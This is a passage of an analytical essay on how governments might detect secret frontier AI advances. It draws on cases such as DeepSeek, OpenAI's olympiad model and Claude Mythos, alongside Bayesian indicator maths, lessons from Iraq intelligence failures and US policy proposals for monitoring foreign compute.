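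Interpretation is a better explanation. Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's links with the military and intelligence agencies, told a conference in June 2025 that DeepSeek had appeared five months after the company's briefing. That was within OpenAI's forecast of four to six months. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI had not expected the first developer to catch up to be Chinese. The forecast could also have been revised sooner, since R1-Lite-Preview came out only ten weeks after o1-preview.

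Officials may have assumed as well that export controls had left Chinese developers without enough chips. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, so

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, this cost about $5.6 million. The V3 report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the full cost of catching up. By the end of January, people who had underrated DeepSeek in December probably thought too highly of it.

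A satellite search would have helped little. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need roughly 2 MW. The image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe missed every site below 10 MW. DeepSeek may have kept the chips in a larger building, but nothing would have marked the run as unusual.

Inattention probably mattered most in government. V3 came out the day after Christmas, during a change of administration, and R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, so most of the officials who might have acted were leaving their jobs or had just started them. Inattention can't explain why American developers were also surprised, since they employ people to read rivals' papers. The developers had seen the evidence but given it too little weight.

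Some people may have overstated their surprise at DeepSeek because it served their interests. OpenAI wanted government support against Chinese competition, and officials who had defended export controls had reason to describe DeepSeek as unforeseeable. Declassified reports could help establish what went wrong. They might show that the agencies warned of DeepSeek in 2024 and were ignored, or that they tried R1-Lite-Preview and wrongly dismissed it.

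### A mathematics model with no visible history

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The contestants had sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, so OpenAI announced the result within four days of getting the problems.

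The capability was developed only shortly before the result. A core team of three had worked on the project for about two months, and Brown wrote that it used recently developed techniques and had surprised many researchers inside OpenAI. An outsider had little chance of detecting it. Publication silence could not have helped either, because an analyst watching hundreds of subjects would have had to wait longer than the project lasted to identify a silence, even on a busy subject.

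An outsider could at least check that the result was unusual. MathArena, a research project that tests public models on new contests, gave several of them the same problems, and the best scored 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. OpenAI had chosen its own markers, three former medallists, but it published the proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that the contest's official markers had given its model 35 points. The two developers had evidently made similar advances at about the same time without outsiders noticing either.

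OpenAI said it would not release a model with this mathematical ability for several months. The announcement therefore gave governments some time before anyone outside the company could use the capability, but OpenAI decided whether and when to announce it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos widely available inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Before that release, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems, because it had looked so capable in training. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after the internal release, and restricted it to partners working on cyber defence.

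The first public trace of Mythos was a security notice from the makers of FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The notice, published at 04:28 UTC on 26 March, disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker take control of a machine over a network. FreeBSD (2026) credited the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" but did not say which Claude model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Mythos had found the 17-year-old flaw and written a working attack without human help.

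Nobody could have inferred this from the notice. Anthropic's public model, Opus 4.6, had already found 112 flaws in the Firefox browser. Carlini and colleagues report that an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw too, with some human guidance. A known model and a skilled person could explain what outsiders saw, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Even after the announcement, one user in the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* could not tell whether the credit meant the public Claude or Mythos.

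The full set of flaws would have been far more revealing. Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, and in a test on Firefox flaws it produced 181 working attacks, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. But Anthropic reports flaws privately and waits for repairs before giving details, and software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws by the time of the announcement. The makers who received the reports had much better evidence than the public, and a home government could have asked them about it.

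The existence of Claude Mythos became public by accident about 22 hours after the FreeBSD notice. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search for them. The company's publishing software made uploads public unless a user changed the setting. Two security researchers found the files, which included a draft announcement of the model. The draft described it as "far ahead" of any other model in cyber capabilities and stated that training was complete. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that early customers were testing it.

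The leak gave the public 12 days' warning, shortening the hidden period from 42 days to 30. It also revealed a great deal of detail, because the file was nearly ready for publication. A leak like this would not help detect a model the developer intended to keep secret, because the developer would not draft a launch announcement for it.

Many organisations knew about Mythos earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many partners had used the model for several weeks by 7 April and that the company had been in "ongoing discussions" with American officials. Government organisations were among the outside testers, although Anthropic doesn't name them or say when they started. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", but the date of the first briefing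 is unclear. So the advance may have been hidden from Washington for a few weeks at most, and from most other governments until the leak.

How quickly others would catch up was a separate problem. In April, Clark told a conference that rivals would have similar systems within months and that Chinese open-weight models would follow 12 to 18 months later (Fortune, 2026). A few months after the conference, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had got closer "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated".

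That claim is hard to assess, because Axios does not name its officials or give a figure for what the agencies had anticipated. The Japanese example is a system from Sakana AI that switches between other companies' public models, and the claim that it equals Mythos comes from Sakana itself. The Chinese example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a general index and ranked second in web development, but neither ranking measures hacking. Still, both systems were public. If the agencies did underestimate them, they expected too little of developers whose work they could see, as many people did with DeepSeek.

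### What was visible before each announcement

The table leaves out anything that emerged only later, except where noted. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to tell whether the sign was there.

| Advance | Publication | People | Compute | Security | Effects | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown | High water use in Iowa, linked to GPT-4 only afterwards | Unknown | Bing chatbot, 5 weeks before | Press report, 6 weeks before |
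| OpenAI's reasoning models | Unknown | Brown's stated aim on joining, 14 months before | Unknown | Staff restrictions, reported only afterwards | None known | Q*, almost 10 months before; Strawberry, 2 months before |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Detailed papers throughout 2024 | Founder's interviews | 10,000 A100s in a published paper | Unknown | V2, 7 months before V3; R1-Lite-Preview, 2 months before R1 | None needed |
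| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Restricted testing, revealed by the leak | FreeBSD notice, 12 days before | Draft announcement, 12 days before |

The "unknown" entries are a weakness of the test and don't count against the indicators. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI published less on reasoning before o1 without counting its papers on the subject and comparing the count with a baseline. The substantial paper it published in May 2023 on training a model to check each step of a solution would be a sensible place to start the count.

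### Leaks compared with indirect signs

Leaks came before three of the five announcements. They were easier to interpret than anything else in the table, because a draft announcement names the model, while a water bill has many possible explanations. The leaks varied widely in quality. The Mythos files came from the company, which confirmed them the same day. The Q* story relied on unnamed sources during a fight over who would run OpenAI, when both sides had reason to exaggerate or play down a discovery.

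A leak also depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. For GPT-4's 50 or so outside experts,

P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

For a team of three like the one behind the mathematics model, the chance of a leak is about 3%. Leaks are therefore most likely when a developer is showing a model to customers and testers, and least likely in the first weeks after a discovery, when a government would benefit most from hearing about it.

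A government can learn more from insiders who brief it directly than from a leak. OpenAI's officials described the reasoning advance before its release and estimated how long their lead would last, which no outside indicator in the table could have done. But such a briefing depends on the developer's willingness to give it, and it reflects the developer's assumptions, which in this case included the belief that the nearest competitor was American.

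Indirect signs were most useful when the developer wasn't trying to hide its work. A careful reader could learn more about DeepSeek from its papers and early models than about OpenAI from any of the leaks. For the four American advances, indirect signs added very little that a government could have used at the time. The main exception was Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft had announced itself.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

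Knowing the result makes the signs look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Even when asked to judge as if they did not know the ending, those people rated it more likely than people who had not been told.

Some of the evidence that DeepSeek's success was obvious in advance would not have singled it out at the time. The Cipher Brief lists admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, an office of 1,950 square metres in Beijing's technology district and headquarters in Hangzhou, a city that offered up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to help developers pay for computing power. In 2023 an analyst could have listed similar signs for several Chinese start-ups. One of them, 01.AI, had a far more famous founder, Kai-Fu Lee, but had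 given up training the largest models by early 2025. The signs that distinguished DeepSeek were its 2024 papers and models.

The test also leaves out failed and ordinary projects. Throughout the second half of 2024, the press reported on Orion, OpenAI's next large model, and some early stories suggested a major advance. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, with a system card that at first described it as "not a frontier model". An analyst who trusted leaks because of Q* would have raised a false alarm over Orion. Without a count of such cases, the fact that leaks preceded three of the five announcements can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Even the rate of three in five is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

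The indicators are harder to test on advances that never became public, because nobody can look those advances up. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times", according to The Washington Times (2025). He may be right, but an assumption people make at all times can't change with the evidence, so it belongs in the prior odds. DeepSeek's record doesn't support it particularly well, since the company released its best models within weeks or months of training them.

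Missing cases can also make leaks look like a more reliable indicator than they are, because developers have less reason to stay quiet about an advance once it has leaked. Suppose developers make 20 advances, of which 12 leak and later become public. The developers announce only 2 of the other 8. A retrospective test would include 14 advances, 12 of which (86%) leaked before becoming public. The true share is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the test would leave out the 6 advances that stayed secret, which are the ones a government would most want to detect.

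## Combining the signals and deciding when to warn

Few signs of past AI advances would have justified a warning on their own, so an analyst usually has to combine several weak ones. If the signs are independent, the analyst can simply combine them by multiplication.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is an assumption. An analyst starts with a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) that a particular developer has a hidden capability gain. Over the next few months, the developer stops publishing on one subject, hires specialists in it, moves computing power from customers to research, and puts new restrictions on one project.

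| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds after this sign | Probability after this sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2 | 2:19 | 10% |
| Hiring | 1.5 | 3:19 | 14% |
| Compute | 3 | 9:19 | 32% |
| Security | 2 | 18:19 | 49% |

No single sign would have raised the probability above 14%, but the four together have a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise it to about 50%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if one sign doesn't make another more likely, both among developers with a hidden gain and among those without one. Suppose silence and new restrictions each appear in 60% of cases with a hidden gain and 30% of cases without. If they are independent, both appear together in 36% of cases with a gain and 9% of cases without, a ratio of 4. If a single commercial policy always produces both, they appear together in 60% and 30% of cases, a ratio of only 2. The analyst should then count them as one sign,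 which lowers the combined ratio from 18 to 9 and the probability of a hidden gain from 49% to 32%.

The absence of a sign also changes the probability. Suppose computing power moves to research in 60% of cases with a hidden gain and 20% of cases without one, which gives the ratio of 3 in the table. If the analyst looks for this shift and doesn't find it, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. With the other three signs present, the probability of a hidden gain is then 14%, compared with 24% if the analyst had left compute out of the calculation.

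The ratios are uncertain. A study of ten known advances could leave the ratio for silence anywhere between 0.9 and 2.9, and that range alone would put the final probability anywhere from 30% to 58%. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If the analyst has overstated all four ratios by a quarter, the probability should be 28% instead of 49%.

Errors in that direction are likely. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their judgements significantly, so an agency could reduce this problem with brief training before anyone estimates a ratio.

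### Screening thirty developers

An agency would watch many developers at once, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose one of 30 developers has a hidden gain. A test detects 90% of hidden gains and gives a false alarm for 5% of developers without one. On average, it produces 0.9 true alarms and 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 false ones, so

share of alarms that are true = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1.45) ≈ 38%.

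This test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, the same as the four signs in the first example. The answer is lower because the starting probability is 1 in 30, or about 3%, instead of 5%. If the agency ran the test every quarter, it would have about six false alarms a year.

A real test would probably be worse. Suppose the agency looks for four independent signs, each of which appears in 60% of cases with a hidden gain and 20% of cases without one. The agency has to decide how many signs should trigger an alarm.

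| Signs needed for an alarm | Hidden gains detected | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 59% | 5% |
| At least 2 | 82% | 18% | 14% |
| At least 3 | 48% | 2.7% | 38% |
| All 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 74% |

Several independent sources help because a developer with nothing to hide will often show one suspicious sign but rarely three. However, none of these rules comes close to detecting 90% of hidden gains with 5% false alarms. An agency that wants its alarms to be right most of the time will miss most hidden gains.

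### How American agencies made both errors in Iraq

The United States underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Official reviews of the 2002 error found that the earlier underestimate had contributed to it.

In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War they learned that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization", according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. Iraq had been pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and had built four centrifuges, which do this by spinning uranium as a gas. The analysts had treated their failure to find a programme as good evidence that no advanced one existed, although their search could easily have missed it.

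International inspectors had missed the work too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments strengthened the system, and inspectors now also investigate suspected secret sites. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version, but a programme that it missed completely would not be known. Laws that require AI developers to report on their own models have a similar weakness, since they work best on developers that are willing to declare what they have.

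In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. An Army centre with expertise in conventional weapons thought rockets very unlikely, which made the CIA more confident. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and most of the agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of this.

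Iraq had stopped trying to build nuclear weapons in 1991, and investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were most likely for rockets. They matched the dimensions and material of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee found the information available before the war already pointed to rockets, so this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

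The analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in a centrifuge. This affects only the top half of the likelihood ratio. Iraq had a rocket programme whether or not it had a nuclear one. Suppose, for illustration, that the rocket engineers had a 60% chance of ordering such tubes and that a centrifuge programme would have had a separate 20% chance. The probability of seeing an order would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 68% with a nuclear programme and 60% without, so

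likelihood ratio = 0.68 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.1.

On these figures the tubes were almost worthless as evidence of a nuclear programme.

Iraq's demand for very precise tubes seemed suspicious because ordinary rockets didn't appear to need such precision. After the war, investigators heard that some engineers had tightened the specifications to improve accuracy, and others because they feared their superiors and wanted to look effective. A foreign analyst would have found it very hard to think of the second explanation. A list of innocent explanations for an AI developer's behaviour will also be incomplete, so an analyst should leave some probability for causes nobody has thought of.

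### Six signs with a shared explanation

The tubes were one of six reasons for the 2002 judgement. The Senate Intelligence Committee lists the others as magnets, high-speed balancing machines, machine tools, efforts to rebuild a staff of weapons specialists, and activity at suspected nuclear sites. Six signs look much stronger than one, and the Department of Energy accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme even though it rejected the tubes as evidence.

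But Iraq's ordinary weapons industry could have produced most of these signs, so the analysts had something much closer to one ambiguous sign than to six independent ones. Missile and rocket factories need machine tools, and the sources who reported the magnets thought they were probably for missiles. From about 1992 Iraq had moved former nuclear staff into military factories, so a site making conventional weapons could easily employ people with a nuclear background.

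Almost all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission also found that frequent items in the president's daily intelligence briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source. The agencies kept using reports from another known fabricator because they had no reliable system for recalling them.

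An AI analyst could avoid this by recording the original source behind every likelihood ratio. Five newspaper articles that repeat one anonymous employee's claim would then count once. If the compute evidence in the first example turned out to be false, the analyst could remove its ratio of 3, which would lower the probability from 49% to 24%.

### When contrary evidence stops counting

In 2002, analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had secret programmes, but found that this suspicion had gradually become a presumption. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". It also attributed the agencies' limited evidence of a nuclear programme partly to successful concealment.

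This breaks a rule of probability. Before an analyst looks for a sign,

P(gain) = P(sign) × P(gain | sign) + P(no sign) × P(gain | no sign).

The probability an analyst assigns before looking for a sign should be a weighted average of the probabilities they would assign after finding it and after not finding it. If finding the sign would raise the estimate, not finding it must lower the estimate, at least a little. An analyst watching AI research would break this rule by treating missing papers as evidence of secrecy and new papers as camouflage. This mistake is harder to make if the analyst writes down in advance which observations would lower the estimate.

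### The record of nuclear estimates

The United States also misjudged the nuclear progress of countries other than Iraq. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo examined American assessments of 16 countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch's 2010 magazine article about this research, *Weapons grade*, reports that the United States overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes American overestimates of some countries and underestimates of others.

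Nine out of 16 is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 80%. This is not a false alarm rate, because a country can have a real programme and still be further from a bomb than analysts believe. The list also includes only countries that someone already suspected, so it can't show how often the United States would miss a programme in a country that nobody was watching.

Judging who was right can take years. Koch gives the example of the American estimate that North Korea had an enrichment programme. The estimate looked doubtful in 2010, because the centrifuge technology North Korea seemed to have received from Pakistan did not prove that it had such a programme. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a large hall of centrifuges. The American warnings of 2002 may still have exaggerated how far the programme had got by then, but the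 basic suspicion looked much more plausible after his visit.

Montgomery-Amo argues that existing policy often distorts intelligence, and that warnings about North Korea became more serious as American policy became more hostile. Worrying intelligence could also have hardened the policy. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the judgements on Iraq. Montgomery-Amo and the commission could both be right, because analysts can absorb the assumptions behind a policy without being pressured.

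The accuracy of agencies' assessments may also change over time. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores American nuclear assessments by country and tests several explanations for an improvement. Agencies could likewise get better at judging AI developers, but only if they record their estimates as probabilities and check them later.

### Deception and known indicators

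A developer that knows which signs a government looks for can try to suppress them. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of cases with a hidden gain and 20% of cases without one, giving a likelihood ratio of 3. If half the developers with a hidden gain that would have shown the sign learn to conceal it, the 60% falls to 30% and the ratio to 1.5. The sign's absence also becomes less reassuring, because its ratio rises from 0.5 to almost 0.9.

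Some signs are harder to suppress than others. A developer can easily publish a few unimportant papers or tell staff not to update their online profiles. But training a very large model requires chips and electricity, which can be slow and expensive to hide. An agency that suspects deliberate concealment should give more weight to signs that are hard to hide.

Monitoring several signs also makes concealment harder. If a developer has a 70% chance of hiding each of four signs, and its success with one doesn't affect the others, its chance of hiding all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. That chance would be higher if one capable security office were responsible for hiding all four.

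Signs can also be false. A company looking for investors might hint at a breakthrough it doesn't have, and a government might exaggerate its progress to discourage an enemy. A claim that outsiders can test is therefore much stronger evidence than a rumour, even one from inside the company.

Concealment does not prove a current advance either. Iraq hid documents and equipment from its old nuclear programme, and made fuller disclosures only after the official who had organised the concealment defected in 1995. Iraq had already ended the programme by then, but its years of deception made this hard to believe. An AI developer might act just as suspiciously to hide a failed training run or a security breach.

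### How much warning time remains

Warning time is the interval between a government recognising a secret advance and that advance having serious effects. An analyst who waits for better evidence shortens the warning time. Suppose the serious effects begin 12 months after the developer makes the advance, the first outside sign appears after three months, and the analyst needs another five months to be confident. The government then has four months of warning time.

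AI capabilities may change a great deal during those first eight months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months,

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(8 ÷ 4) = 4.

If a developer's models could at first do tasks that take a person ten hours, they could do 40-hour tasks by the time the analyst was confident. The Institute for Progress uses a slower doubling time of about seven months, which gives a growth factor of 2.2 instead of 4. Neither factor measures danger directly, since a task four times as long isn't necessarily four times as harmful. Both factors could be too low if a hidden gain sped up research.

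Governments add delays of their own. Stalin ordered uranium research to resume almost a year after the Soviet secret police received the British report on the atomic bomb. Something that doubles every four months would grow nearly sevenfold during an 11-month delay.

Even a public advance may leave little time to prepare. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. By that estimate, the United States had about four months to strengthen its defences, even though Anthropic had announced Mythos in April.

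The table ranks the indicators by how early they could appear. The lead times are rough judgements based on past cases, and a developer that started with plenty of chips or specialists might never show the first three indicators.

| Rank | Indicator | Likely timing | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre construction and grid connections | Months or years before a large training run | The developer will have more computing power |
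| 2 | Hiring of specialists | Up to a year or more before a result | The developer is interested in a subject |
| 3 | Chip purchases | Months before a training run | The developer could train a larger model |
| 4 | Publication silence | Starts when a subject seems valuable, but analysts may need months to confirm it | Managers may be protecting an idea |
| 5 | Security measures | Often around the time of a promising result | The developer has something it wants to protect |
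| 6 | Leaks | Days to months before an announcement, usually after early results | Sometimes the model or method itself |
| 7 | Effects of the system | After the capability exists | The system works |

The signals would appear in a different order if the breakthrough were a better algorithm that needed no new hardware. Silence or a leak might then be the first sign, and a government could have no warning until the developer had the capability.

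### Matching the response to the evidence

A government doesn't have to choose between ignoring a sign and announcing an emergency. A response is worth making if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

probability of a gain × loss avoided > probability of no gain × cost of a false alarm.

The minimum probability is therefore

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + loss avoided).

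The table applies this formula to five responses. The cost ratios are invented, and each government would have to choose its own.

| Response | Cost if false : loss avoided if true | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more information | 1:19 | 5% |
| Ask the developer directly | 1:9 | 10% |
| Make a legal demand | 1:3 | 25% |
| Contact another government | 2:3 | 40% |
| Issue a public warning | 4:1 | 80% |

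The 49% in the first example would justify every response except a public warning. If the same policy caused both the silence and the security, the figure would be 32%, which would justify a legal demand but not diplomatic contact. So whether a government counts two signs as one or two can change what it does.

**Collecting more information** is a suitable response to weak evidence because it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. For the same reason, the Air Force could tolerate 111 false radioactivity alerts before it detected the Soviet bomb. If an agency monitoring AI noticed a drop in published papers, it could check hiring and electricity records before telling anyone outside the agency.

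**A direct question** is useful only if a developer with a hidden gain would answer it differently from one without. Asking "Do you have a secret breakthrough?" wouldn't help, since both would probably say no. A government could instead ask the developer to run its best internal model on problems officials have written. Scher lists testing models for unexplained capability gains among the ways to check declared AI developers. The developer could still hold back its best model, so officials would also want records of which models its researchers use. Asking about a particular project also tells the developer which of its activities has attracted attention.

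The power to demand information by law belongs mainly to a developer's home government. The Institute for Progress notes that the United States used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to collect information privately from frontier developers. The US government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it. A government that waits for an emergency before creating such powers could lose much of its warning time to court challenges.

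**Diplomatic contact** lets a foreign government ask for an explanation. Arms control treaties can also provide for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and that country cannot refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever used this right. Governments may not have needed it, but the political consequences of accusing another country could also discourage them. No comparable right exists for AI.

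A public warning may be right at a much lower probability if an attack is imminent and people can protect themselves, for example by repairing their software. In other cases, more caution is needed because a warning is hard to take back. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Intelligence officials already had serious doubts about Curveball, one of the sources behind that case, but their doubts never reached Powell. A warning should therefore state the probability and the main weaknesses in the evidence.

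Analysts should also estimate the probability of a hidden gain before anyone considers how bad it would be. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* says that some American estimates of the Soviet Union relied on worst-case judgements, either alongside the most likely ones or in place of them. If analysts raise a 20% probability to 50% out of caution, and officials then lower their threshold for warning because the danger is so great, the government has counted the same danger twice.

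### What a false alarm could cost

A false alarm could make governments and developers take risks they would otherwise avoid. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses this in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know how far their rivals have got. Each may assume the worst and expand its own programme, which alarms the others. In extreme cases, a government may decide that attacking now is safer than falling behind. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, emphasises that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if the capability they fear is impossible.

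Miles Brundage is more concerned about speed. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so. A false report that a rival had pulled ahead could therefore lead to less testing and weaker security, even if no government responded. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the 1940s, when fear of a German bomb helped persuade the United States to build its own.

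Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster development would be safer. Kreps thinks rapid progress could shorten the period of uncertainty if governments can see enough of it, while Brundage thinks haste itself causes accidents. A false alarm is harmful on either view, because it adds to the confusion that worries Kreps and the competitive pressure that worries Brundage. A correct private warning could reduce the confusion, but publishing it might still intensify the race.

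False alarms can also harm domestic policy. The Institute for Progress worries that frightened politicians could adopt badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Officials who have acted on several mistaken warnings may also ignore the next one. But staying silent is risky too, particularly when capabilities double in months. A government that waited for 80% certainty before doing anything would usually act too late.

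### The Institute for Progress proposals

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, August 2026) contains 23 recommendations. Two of them would directly affect how well the United States could detect a hidden advance abroad.

The first concerns intelligence collection. Fist and colleagues want the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI to set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, with its own leadership and shared computer systems. Its analysts and others across the intelligence agencies would have access to all raw intercepts and reports from human sources on the subject. The agencies would also hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collected. One of the organisation's main tasks would be to warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. A classified presidential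 memorandum would set all this up.

Past cases support bringing the evidence together. In 1942 Soviet officials kept Flerov's warning and the British report apart, and in September 1949 the CIA published an outdated forecast of the Soviet bomb after the Air Force had found debris from the bomb. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises Houghton's argument that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because General Groves controlled it centrally, and failed against the Soviet Union because it was less centralised. But central control doesn't guarantee good judgement, since Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb. A single organisation could also suppress disagreement, and in the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the Department of Energy's separate experts were right.

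Wider access to raw intelligence also increases the risk that someone will leak it or expose a source. The proposal also concentrates on China, although American companies develop most of the leading models. The government could learn more about those companies from legal reporting requirements and from its own testing centre, whose annual budget the Institute for Progress wants to raise to at least $84 million.

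The other recommendation is that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's cooperation. Fist and colleagues argue that an international agreement on AI would be unreliable if a country could hide large data centres. They also think that governments may need an agreement before engineers have finished the technology to verify it, and would then have to rely on spies and satellites for much of the verification. They compare this with the way American agencies track nuclear material and help international inspectors. A register of AI chips, which is a separate proposal, would give the agencies sales records to compare with satellite images.

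Computing power is worth monitoring because it is expensive and hard to hide on a large scale. But satellites can miss small data centres, and better algorithms keep reducing the size of the site a given model needs. The Institute for Progress reports that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year, so monitoring would be better at detecting a country trying to reach the frontier than one copying last year's best model.

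A developer may also train its models abroad. The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it rented in Thailand. If so, even a complete survey of data centres in China would have missed those chips. Identifying customers like Moonshot would require cooperation from cloud companies and perhaps the Thai government.

Monitoring could also alarm the country being monitored. A detailed map of its data centres would help to verify an agreement, but would be equally useful for planning an attack on them. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually managed a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Scher notes that their arms control treaties, beginning with SALT I in 1972, explicitly allowed each side to use its own satellites and other remote sensors and forbade the other to interfere with them. The United States and China have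 no such agreement on AI, and Fist and colleagues suggest that the two governments begin discussing which verification methods each would accept.
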